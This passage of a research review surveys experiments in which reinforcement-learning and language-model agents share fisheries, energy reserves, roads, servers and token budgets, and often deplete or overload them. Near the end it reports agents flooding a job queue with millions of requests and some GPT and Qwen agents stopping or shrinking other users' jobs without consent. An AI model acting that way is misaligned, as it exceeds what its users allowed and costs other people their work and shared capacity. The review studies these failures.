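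The number of agents also matters. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained one PPO agent alone and then added others one at a time, up to seven. Groups of two to four agents kept a good harvest in all five training runs, but with five or more agents in the same orchard, the harvest collapsed. Willis and colleagues attribute this to each harvester bearing a smaller share of the damage as the group grows. The fishery models also predict more overuse as users are added, but they do not predict a sudden collapse between four and five agents. The point at which the collapse occurs probably depends on the map and the regrowth rates.

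Once a group has become greedy, one agent has little reason to change, because it would earn less by holding back. Two studies support this but disagree about whether a cooperative group is stable. Willis and colleagues mixed greedy and restrained policies and found that the greedy policy earned more no matter how many of the other agents were restrained. Guo and colleagues ran the same test on their own open map and found that restraint earned more if everyone else was restrained, but not if some of the others were greedy.

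### Why PPO agents may stay in the collapsed state

In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learning and PPO in a game with five agents and a beam that removes its target. Q-learning reproduced the collapse and the later recovery, though the paper shows only a single run. PPO agents collapsed and did not recover, even with longer training or different algorithm settings.

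Caftory and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data each method learns from. Q-learning with a neural network stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, so it can keep using examples from before the collapse for a while. PPO trains on recent play and then discards it. Once every agent is greedy, each new batch of data comes from a depleted map and contains no examples that would help the agents learn a better policy. Caftory and colleagues did not establish this explanation by experiment.

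Random exploration could also play a part. In the 2017 experiment, the Q-learners acted at random at least 10 percent of the time. With eight actions, that meant an average of at least one random shot every 80 steps, so the agents kept getting evidence of what the beam does when apples are scarce. A PPO agent that learns while apples are plentiful that shooting is useless may almost stop shooting. If shooting would bring it more reward, as it did for Perolat's agents, the PPO agent is failing to maximize its own reward. On that reading, the incentives cause the collapse and poor exploration prolongs it.

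These experiments give much stronger support for the collapse than for the recovery. Agents trained on their own rewards overused the apples under Q-learning, A3C and PPO. The recovery has appeared only under Q-learning, and it depended on agents being able to remove one another.

### Replacing the reward with a learned one

The remedy that Caftory and colleagues propose, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction, changes what the agents are trying to maximise. It repeats three steps:

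1. The agents play complete episodes, and a program scores each episode by a chosen group measure, such as efficiency.
2. A neural network called the reward model assigns a number to each combination of observation and action. Training adjusts it so that these numbers add up to more over the better of two episodes than over the worse one. If the sums are *s₁* and *s₂*, the model's estimate of the probability that the first episode is better is exp(*s₁*)/(exp(*s₁*) + exp(*s₂*)), and training moves this estimate towards the correct answer.
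3. Each agent updates its policy with PPO, using the model's number for its own observation and action as its reward in place of the apples it collected.

Eating the last apples in a patch tends to produce poor episodes, so the model should learn to give that action a low reward. An agent's reward then reflects the harm it does to the group, and PPO can learn from that reward without any change to the algorithm.

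Caftory and colleagues tried two versions. One adds up the predicted rewards of all agents in an episode. The other compares individual agents' records and treats each as good or bad according to the episode it came from. Over five runs each, both versions consistently escaped the collapse and settled into stable cooperation, and neither consistently outperformed the other.

The version that added up all the agents' rewards learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four apples around it, although nobody had programmed in the regrowth rule. The version based on individual records showed no clear difference but still worked, so learning to protect isolated apples cannot fully explain the recovery.

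The results depend on which group measure the program uses to score episodes. When it used efficiency alone, equality steadily declined in the version based on individual records. Using efficiency multiplied by equality kept equality high in both versions without reducing the harvest, although the initial collapse was deeper.

Caftory and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. They tested it in one game, where all the agents learn in the same way and the scores are exact. A real application might have to rely on inconsistent human judgements instead. The method also requires someone who can observe whole episodes and set every agent's reward, such as a designer who trains the entire group. If each agent has a different owner, an owner could gain by keeping its own agent on the original reward while the others switch, which would recreate the dilemma among the owners.

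## How language-model agents deplete a renewable resource

The agents in the apple game had to learn by trial and error how apples regrow. A language-model agent can read the rules before its first harvest and, if the designer allows it, agree with the others on a harvest limit. In most of the experiments below, the model gets no further training during the test, and the agent's "reward" is only a goal described in its prompt. The agent's behavior therefore depends on what the model learned earlier, largely from human writing, and on how the prompt presents the situation.

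### The GovSim lake

The best-known test is GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running the same model, share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each simulated month has three steps:

1. Every agent privately chooses a catch, and all the catches happen at once.
2. The agents learn what each of them caught and can talk freely.
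3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

A run lasts twelve months unless the stock falls below 5 tons and the fishery collapses permanently. The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons per agent, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If the stock is smaller, the group can take half of it each month and the rest will grow back to the same size. If every agent takes 20 tons from a full lake, no fish are left after one month.

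Piatti and colleagues worded the instructions so as not to encourage either cooperation or greed. They also put the same arithmetic into two other stories, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. Each model played each story five times:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
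| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

With most models, the agents exhausted the resource in the first month. Agents running Llama-3-70B, for example, took an average of 20 tons each, which together emptied the lake. The first discussion comes after the first harvest, so these groups collapsed before the agents could talk to each other. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

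To find out what the weaker models lacked, Piatti and colleagues tested them on separate skills. In one test, the models chose how much to harvest without any group discussion. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time, and scores on this test accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models. They concluded that most models failed to work out how greedy harvesting would affect the group over time. The correlation alone does not establish this, because a more capable model would probably do better on both measures.

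### Talking, and asking "what if everyone did this?"

Piatti and colleagues then removed the discussion step for the four models that had survived in more than 10 percent of runs, and the agents overused the resource by 22 percent more. When they could talk, they usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level, although nothing enforced it. Ostrom's laboratory groups also kept to agreements that nobody enforced.

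The second change used universalization, a principle from moral philosophy that judges an action by what would happen if everyone did it. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent's total harvest rose by 29 units. However, the sentence gave the sustainable amount as a number, so agents no longer had to work it out from how the resource regrows. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the moral principle from the effect of being given the number.

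Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted the full year in every run, as did a newer model, DeepSeek-V3. The other nine models lasted one or two months. With the added sentence, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama-3 models also lasted the year, but the fishery still collapsed in the first month with two Llama-2 models.

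The sentence helped even GPT-4o, which had already preserved the lake by catching much less than it safely could. With the sentence, its catch rose from 71 to 116 tons per agent, out of a possible 120.

Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the game, in which five housemates had to remove rubbish that kept accumulating. It was designed to be mathematically equivalent to the fishery. Of the eleven models that played both versions, three lasted the year in every run with fish, and eight did so with rubbish. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns with the rubbish, which they never did with the fish. Poor arithmetic therefore cannot fully explain the fishery's collapses, and how the models understood the situation also mattered.

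Discussion can correct a greedy agent only if enough fish survive the first harvest. In mixed groups, GPT-4o-mini took too much in the first month, then cut back when others proposed catching 10 tons each. A group with one such agent and four running DeepSeek-V3 still lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted the year, and with three or four the fish stock collapsed almost immediately. The outcome also depended on which model the other agents ran. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four running GPT-4-turbo led to collapse after about four months. Piatti and colleagues had already found that a newcomer told to be selfish made GPT-4o groups less likely to survive.

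### What newer models do

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports much better results, but in a game adapted from GovSim that is evidently easier. Groups running GPT-5 preserved the shared resource for all twelve rounds in all five runs, and so did groups running GPT-4o-mini, which had collapsed in the first month when Curvo and colleagues tested it. The adapted game's highest group payoff comes from extracting nothing, whereas GovSim's agents gain only by harvesting. GPT-5's record is therefore weak evidence about how it would manage GovSim's lake.

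Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, stayed closer to the original rules but added hunger. Each of the five agents needs 7 tons a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. The full lake can supply 50 tons a round, well above the 35 that the group needs. Rehm ran eight models five times each. Without any power to make binding rules, groups reached the end with nobody starving in 52.5 percent of runs. Five of the models show how differently they behaved:

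| Model | Runs with nobody starving | Average rounds completed | Rounds with an unsustainable total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 12.0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 10.0 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 11.0 | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 2.6 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 12.0 | 0% |

The bottom two models failed in opposite ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round until the lake collapsed. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but its agents caught so little that on average fewer than two of the five were left at the end. GPT-5.4 Mini harvested exactly 70 percent of what the lake could supply, or 7 tons per agent. This would happen if each agent took what it needed without considering what the lake could sustain.

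A second condition supports that reading. Rehm let the lake's capacity shrink to 65 tons, so that it could supply only 32.5 tons a round. Early surpluses were just large enough to cover the later shortage if the agents saved them. GPT-5.4 Mini had succeeded in every run of the earlier condition, but here its lake collapsed after eight rounds every time. Across all eight models, only 5 percent of runs succeeded.

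The way agents overuse the resource also seems to have changed since 2024. Rehm found that a single agent almost never took more than the whole group's sustainable harvest. These groups failed because the agents' moderate catches added up to more than that.

The way an agent reasons can make a large difference, even with the same model and rules. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without communication, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a medium-sized open model. Agents given a standard reasoning prompt lasted 5.6 of the twelve rounds in the fishery, 2.6 in the pasture and 1.4 in the pollution story, an average of about 3.2.

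One alternative prompt had each agent infer the others' intentions and choose an action to complement them, which reduced the average time a group lasted to about two rounds. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent which expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Another prompt also involved prediction, but it had agents test hypotheses about one another's strategies, and it raised the average to 5.6 rounds. The most successful prompt, which Yuan and colleagues designed, had each agent decide whether the group needed to divide the resource and then take only its own share. Those groups lasted 10.2 rounds on average. The model could evidently show restraint, but it did not do so reliably without this guidance.

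None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Researchers often choose smaller or older ones. For example, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran GovSim in August with models including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. It is not yet known whether today's best models would preserve the original lake.

### An energy reserve that lasts only while it is plentiful

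Rehm's shrinking lake suggests that scarcity matters more than the mere presence of a shared resource. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in their July 2026 energy experiment by changing only how fast a reserve regrows.

Four identical agents each manage a household with solar power. Each household has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Even if it stores its whole surplus in its own battery, it is 2.75 kWh short, so the four households need a total of 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve. An agent can request energy from the reserve, contribute some of its surplus to it, or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. The household buys any remaining shortfall from the utility grid at a high price.

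The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full, the level at which it regrows fastest. Each agent is told to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasts. The agents cannot communicate or see one another's past choices, and they do not know that the run ends after 24 rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each of three models ten times in each condition. The table shows how far the reserve was, on average, below its fastest-growing level:

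| Demand as a multiple of peak regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 1.2 | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The agents preserved the reserve when regrowth could cover their demand and otherwise drained it. At the highest scarcity, they effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs, typically after 14 to 20 rounds. They needed more than 93 percent of their expensive grid energy in the second half of the run, so they had mostly harmed their own later supply.

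During the first twelve rounds at that level of scarcity, the agents' requests averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth, almost exactly what they would have requested if each had covered its remaining 2.75 kWh. The households could have kept the reserve steady by each cutting about half a kWh a night, and every household had 3 kWh that it could switch off.

Slow recovery did not cause the depletion, which also occurred when the reserve regrew quickly and demand was raised to match. Asking the models to reason for longer reduced Gemini's shortfall from 46 to 10 percent but did not significantly change the results for GPT or Grok.

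### Self-interest, impatience or a misleading description

To show that scarcity did not make depletion inevitable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what two kinds of idealised decision-maker would do with the same reserve. In both calculations, a kWh bought from the grid costs twice as much as a kWh of demand switched off, and a discount factor reduces the weight of later costs.

- The *planner* is a coordinator. It chooses one policy for all four households to minimise their combined costs.
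- Under *open access*, each household chooses the policy that minimises its own costs, given what the others do.

The planner preserves the reserve at both levels of scarcity, whether the discount factor is 0.95 or 0.90. The selfish households do so only at 0.95, because each would then suffer enough from an empty reserve later to hold back now. A loss 14 rounds away counts for 49 percent of an immediate one at 0.95, but only 23 percent at 0.90.

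The language-model agents drained the reserve about as much as selfish households with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that self-interest alone did not cause the depletion, but they do not claim that the models have an internal discount factor.

The agents may also have depleted the reserve because they misunderstood how it regrows, which the prompt makes especially plausible. It described the renewable source as giving "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". That is true only while the reserve is more than half full. Below that level, where the reserve was for most of the time in the scarce runs, a smaller reserve regrows more slowly. An agent that took the description literally would expect a withdrawal to increase the next day's inflow. It could see the current expected inflow, but had no record of how the inflow had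 fallen. The prompt did warn that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity, but that is a separate effect from slower regrowth.

The idealised households, by contrast, chose their policies using the exact regrowth formula, so the comparison mixes differences in patience and knowledge. Giving the agents the formula, or a history of the reserve, would help separate the two.

### Fishers trained on a collective reward

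If self-interest contributes to depletion, training agents for their group's success might reduce it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small organisation, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. The agents share one set of weights, and every action in a run receives credit based on the organisation's total reward. The training tasks were mostly practical work in fields such as software, science and finance.

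Zarov and colleagues then tested how this training carried over to cooperation games. In a fishing game similar to GovSim, agents requested between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota at every training stage they tested, and the stock never collapsed.

The fishers did much better than the energy agents, but this does not show that collective rewards were the reason. The fishers received the sustainable quota from the game, as the GovSim agents did from the universalization sentence, while the energy agents had to work out a safe level themselves. The fishers were also close to the quota at the earliest checkpoint, and their requests were highest at the last one. An otherwise identical model trained on individual rewards would have been a better comparison.

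The same model was much less generous in games that required it to give something up for others. In a public goods game, each agent decides how much of its money to put into a pool that benefits everyone, including those who give nothing. Contributions peaked at 81 percent of the agents' money after 100 training steps, fell to 31 percent at step 150 and ended at 50 to 53 percent. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent.

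In another game, eight agents on two teams could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team or put them into a pool that benefited everyone. The shared pool never received more than 1 percent of the tokens. Training reduced the spending against the other team from 56 percent of tokens to between 10 and 12 percent, but the agents kept most of the tokens this freed or gave them to their own team.

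The agents also became less willing to depend on one another. In a stag hunt, everyone does best by hunting a stag together, but each agent can choose a smaller, guaranteed reward instead. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent during training. The agents' written reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed reward, but not to self-interest. Zarov and colleagues conclude that the model cooperates when others enforce cooperation or when cooperating benefits it within the game, and cooperates less when cooperation depends on trust. Training with a group reward therefore did not make the agents generally willing to contribute to a group.

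### What the tests can show about real deployments

A survival rate from one of these games does not predict how a deployed system will behave, because changing the scenario from fish to rubbish, or changing the reasoning prompt, can turn collapse into success with the same model. The samples are also small. GPT-4o survived in 8 of 15 runs (53 percent) in the original GovSim, which is compatible with a true survival rate of about 30 to 75 percent.

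Lasting twelve months is also a weak standard. Suppose a group in GovSim always takes 6 percent more than the sustainable amount, the largest excess that Zarov and colleagues observed in their own fishing game. The fish stock shrinks by 6 percent a month, but about 48 tons remain after a year, so the group still passes. A group can also pass while leaving much of the possible harvest uncaught, as GPT-4o did with about 40 percent of it in the reproduction. Studies need to report total harvest and the trend in the stock alongside the survival rate.

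The settings leave out much that would matter in practice. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that real resources regrow less predictably and have users with different interests. Most of the experiments put copies of one model in identical roles, while deployed agents may have different owners, instructions and tools. Operators can also impose quotas or cut off an agent that takes too much. These differences could make depletion more or less likely.

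The experiments give better evidence of what changes the outcome within a given system. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only the regrowth rate in their main comparison, so they can attribute the depletion in that setting to scarcity. Rehm found a similar pattern in a different game, where GPT-5.4 Mini went from complete success to complete failure when the group's needs exceeded the lake's sustainable supply by 8 percent. A developer who tests a group of agents only while the shared resource is plentiful could therefore miss the failure.

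## How similar agents overload or waste shared capacity

A road or a web server works well up to some number of simultaneous users, but becomes congested and slows down or fails when more arrive at once. Unlike overfishing, which depletes the stock, a jam today doesn't reduce tomorrow's capacity. Unused capacity is also lost, because it can't be saved for the next rush hour. A group that shares such a resource has to spread out its demand, which is hard for agents that all decide in the same way.

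### One coin or a hundred

Suppose 100 agents share a server that can handle 60 requests a second, and each agent has a 50 percent chance of sending a request in any given second. If the agents decide independently, the server gets 50 requests a second on average, and more than 60 in only about 2 percent of seconds. If they run the same model on the same information and always make the same decision, the average is still 50, but the server is overloaded with 100 requests half the time and idle the rest.

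Partial similarity also does harm. If *N* agents each send a request with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is *ρ*, the variance of total demand is

*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

The square root of this, the standard deviation, measures how far demand typically differs from its average. In the example, it is 5 requests with no correlation and 50 with perfect correlation. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 16.5.

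Better forecasting does not prevent overload if every agent makes the same forecast. If 100 agents predict that a server will be quiet, they all send requests and make it busy. Economists call this the El Farol bar problem, after a bar that is enjoyable only when it is not too crowded. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, argue that unpredictability works as a safety mechanism in such cases.

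### A warning that keeps a road jammed

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every simulated day. If a fraction *x* of the agents took a road, the trip took 20 + 80*x* minutes, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Coin tosses would have averaged 60.8. The agents' results depended on what they learned each day:

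| Daily information | Average trip |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's own past trips | 96 minutes |
| Both roads' times from the day before | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the road that had been less crowded | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many others might follow it | 95 minutes |

When the agents knew only their own trips, nearly all changed roads every day, and the jam moved back and forth. After the warning, about 96 percent of them stayed on one road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. The jam lasted all 100 days that Ezaki and colleagues simulated.

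In this jam, 47 agents took one road and 3 took the other. An agent on the crowded road needed 95 minutes, but would have needed only 26 if it alone had switched roads. Incentives therefore cannot explain the jam, because these agents, unlike the petrol-car drivers in the payoff table, were making a mistake by their own measure.

In groups of 20 agents that otherwise received the previous day's travel times, warning just five agents lowered the average trip from 71 to 65 minutes, because those five avoided the road that the others favoured. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also became less likely to take the emptier road after a warning, but they did not settle on one road. Groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split between the roads. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided, and their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared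 with 80 for the agents.

### New capacity that goes unused

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, November 2026), the same researchers examined how agents respond when capacity increases. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline, and each round they chose between two servers. Server B could always process two jobs a round. Server A was down at first and then recovered, with room for six, but the status report lagged and still listed it as unavailable.

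An agent first had to discover server A's recovery. In a controlled test where no agent had yet succeeded at A, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 made 1,152 choices under the ordinary instructions or a reminder of the rules, and never chose A. Ezaki and colleagues then added a 69-word explanation that A could recover and would stay up afterwards. Luna then chose A 58 percent of the time and Haiku 99 percent when the status report gave each server's observation time, but they almost never chose it when the report was more compact.

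Once agents knew that A was working, they had to avoid all going there. In the last round of another controlled test, nine jobs remained. If *m* agents choose A and the rest choose B, the group completes

min(*m*, 6) + min(9 − *m*, 2)

jobs. A coordinator could send seven agents to A and two to B and complete eight. If all nine choose A, they complete six. If each chooses A independently with a probability of 0.74, they complete 7.40 on average, the most that agents with one common probability can expect.

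All the agents saw a correct record of one successful request at server A. After that, Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to A and completed about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server, B, and completed 4.9. An agent that joined eight others at A had a two-in-three chance of success, but it would have been certain to succeed as the only agent at B. Telling Haiku that nine agents were competing did not change its choices.

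A random number in the prompt helped two of the models, although the prompt did not explain what the number was for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight, in 24 groups per condition:

| Model | No number | One number for the whole group | A different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
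| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The conditions in the last two columns used the same prompts, distributed differently among the groups. Sol and Gemini each chose A about equally often in both conditions. Sol did worse with a common number because whole groups reacted to it together, and in 7 of the 24 groups most agents moved to the small server. Haiku ignored the numbers until it was given an explicit rule to choose B if its number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. It then completed 7.46 jobs on average, as did Sol.

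Choosing the same server did no harm when it had enough room. With only six jobs left, or with a second round before the deadline, all the agents could choose A and still finish as many jobs as possible.

### When more sophisticated agents do worse

Mori and Johnson tested whether more capable models cope better with limited capacity. In their main comparison, four agents decided each round whether to request one unit from a source that could serve two. If each agent had decided by coin toss, they would have overloaded the source in 31 percent of rounds. Groups running smaller models, such as GPT-3.5, overloaded it in 54 percent, and groups running larger ones, such as GPT-4, in 72.5 percent. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities the prompts gave the agents.

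The scoring accounts for much of this overload. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and the source was not overloaded, or if it held back and the source was overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point. Under these rules, independent selfish agents at equilibrium request a unit 65 percent of the time, which overloads the source in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models did about as badly as these selfish agents would, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

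Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, published in March, used the same scoring and varied four factors. Johnson calls them nature (whether the agents run different models), nurture (whether each learns from its results), culture (whether agents form groups) and resources (how scarce the capacity is). Seven agents competed for a capacity of between one and six, at five levels of sophistication:

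1. Each agent requests at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents.
2. Identical models learn from their results.
3. Different models do not learn.
4. Different models learn.
5. Different models learn and also form groups.

From the third level up, a small language model reads the recent demand figures and predicts the next one. A program turns the prediction into a probability that there will be room. Each agent tends either to follow this prediction or to do the opposite, and learning changes that tendency.

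When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, random requests caused the least overload and identical learning models caused the most. When capacity was above about 60 percent of that number, agents at the two most sophisticated levels caused almost no overload. The crossover stayed near one half in groups of 11 and 15 agents.

Johnson explains this by the size of the groups that form. At the fifth level, the seven agents typically split into three that follow the predictions, three that oppose them, and one on its own. Members of a group tend to act together, and three simultaneous requests overload a source that can serve two but not one that can serve four. Identical learners can form a single herd of seven, which is too large for any capacity in the experiment. Group formation therefore helps when it breaks up larger herds. With 15 agents, it reduced overload by 11.9 percentage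 points when capacity was 40 percent of the population, but increased it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67 percent.

The experiment is better evidence for this arithmetic than for a general claim about intelligence. Its models were small and old, with at most 410 million parameters, and hand-written code supplied the learning and grouping. The random requests also had an advantage because their probability was set correctly from the start. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to use identical cheap software. That software would need to be given both numbers, which the agents at the higher levels did not have.

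Johnson also reports that some agents benefit from scarcity. With a capacity of one, the resource was overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet the agents that followed the predictions won 84 percent of the time. Most of these wins gave the agents no access to the resource, because holding back during an overload also counts as a win.

### Flooding a queue

Agents can also overload a service by sending requests too often. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs, or more than 20,000 requests per accepted job.

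Anthropic attributes such failures to agents making the same choice in the same situation, and gives other examples:

- Of 30 agents that started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
- In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- Asked to build something impressive, more than half of a group chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have talked to one another about it.
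- In a repeated game where cooperation paid, all the agents stopped cooperating at the same moment.

Similarity probably only partly explains the flooded queue. An agent that asks less often than the others is more likely to miss the next free place, so even very different agents would have a reason to keep asking. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and often different models.

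### Crawlers on code-hosting sites

Crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, have already flooded code-hosting websites with requests while collecting training data for language models. SourceHut (2025), a small hosting service, reported a disruption that began on 23 January 2025 and took two weeks to resolve. A second notice, in March, covers a one-week disruption. The notices count both periods entirely as downtime, although parts of the service kept working. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, SourceHut's founder, Drew DeVault (2025), reported spending 20 to 100 percent of each week's working time dealing with the crawlers.

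SourceHut blocked several large cloud providers, which also cut off legitimate users there. It then made logged-out visitors' browsers solve a small calculation before showing them a page. The added computation discourages requests, much as a higher cost of fishing keeps vessels away. But in June 2026 SourceHut (2026) reported that crawlers had got past its usual defences, and it had to switch off many pages for a time.

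Crawlers also strain the Linux kernel's code site. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) reports about six million requests a day for seemingly random pages of old code. A third of them now get through by solving the calculation, even after the site made it harder. Producing these pages keeps 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores busy, and Ryabitsev estimates that only about 2 percent of the traffic is legitimate. The crawlers could get the same data far more efficiently by downloading the full history, which anyone can do in one operation.

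According to Ryabitsev, badly designed automated testing systems, not the crawlers, are what usually take the site down. These systems may copy a large repository from 20 machines at the same moment, which would be harmless if the machines took turns.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, cite SourceHut as a case of AI systems degrading a shared resource. It is at least a case of AI developers doing so, but a crawler may be an ordinary program that doesn't use a language model to make decisions, and site administrators infer its purpose from its behaviour. DeVault (2026) writes in *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs* that projects written largely by AI tend to run wasteful automated tests and update their code very often, which can also cause outages. This behaviour is closer to what happens in the experiments.

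### A separate agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and can send one another messages. They built 77 scenarios in four environments:

- **Token budget** (25 scenarios): the agents of 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of tokens, the units of text that models process.
- **Merge queue** (3 scenarios): four programmers want their code changes tested and accepted before a release deadline, using one or two shared test machines.
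- **Clinic** (24 scenarios): urgent patients need appointments in a full calendar, and the routine patients they displace need new ones.
- **Personal assistants** (25 scenarios): 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a particular request.

In each scenario, a coordinator served everyone in some runs, and each person had a separate agent in others. The users' wishes competed but left room for compromise, unlike the conflicting instructions that led agents to sabotage one another in another Anthropic experiment. The table compares coordinators with teams that could exchange messages, as a share of the best possible result:

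| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the personal-assistant scenarios, coordinators fulfilled the particular request about twice as often as teams did.

In one scenario, agents can waste a shared token budget by doing nothing. Four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, the budget is 100 million, and all the jobs start automatically. If nobody intervenes, the budget runs out after about five hours, with the jobs about a third done and none finished. The agents have to stop some jobs early so that the others can finish. One researcher says that Friday would be fine, but somebody still has to act on that.

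In large teams, most agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever took an action fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger teams also scored lower, which Paliskara and colleagues link especially to tokens spent on jobs that never finished. Teams without messages did even worse, reaching 7 percent of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5.

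GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 agents never did. A language model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group could gain while individual users lost their work.

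Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight, but not sixteen. That comparison favours the leads, because the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

Results from the merge queue suggest that clear priorities matter more than having a leader. Teams without clear priorities put the more valuable of two changes first in 19 to 49 percent of pairs, while coordinators did so in at least 97 percent. Having a leader, a stated order of priority and an early decision to drop the last change raised teams to 97 percent of the best result. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the stated order alone, and Sonnet 5 agents did about as well with the stated order and an instruction to drop the last change.

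In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that could exchange messages succeeded in 69.5 percent of cases, against 81 percent for teams that had only the shared calendar and patient notes. Often an agent had all the facts about an urgent patient but still booked a later day or offered an alternative. Telling agents to book a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised success from 71 to 95 percent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 percent for Sonnet 5.

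Having a lead made almost no difference for the personal assistants, because the problem was timing. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs it ordered before reading the message. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73 percent of these cases and Sonnet 5 teams in 62 percent, compared with 46 and 30 percent in reruns without the check.

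## What one over-consuming agent does to a group that holds back

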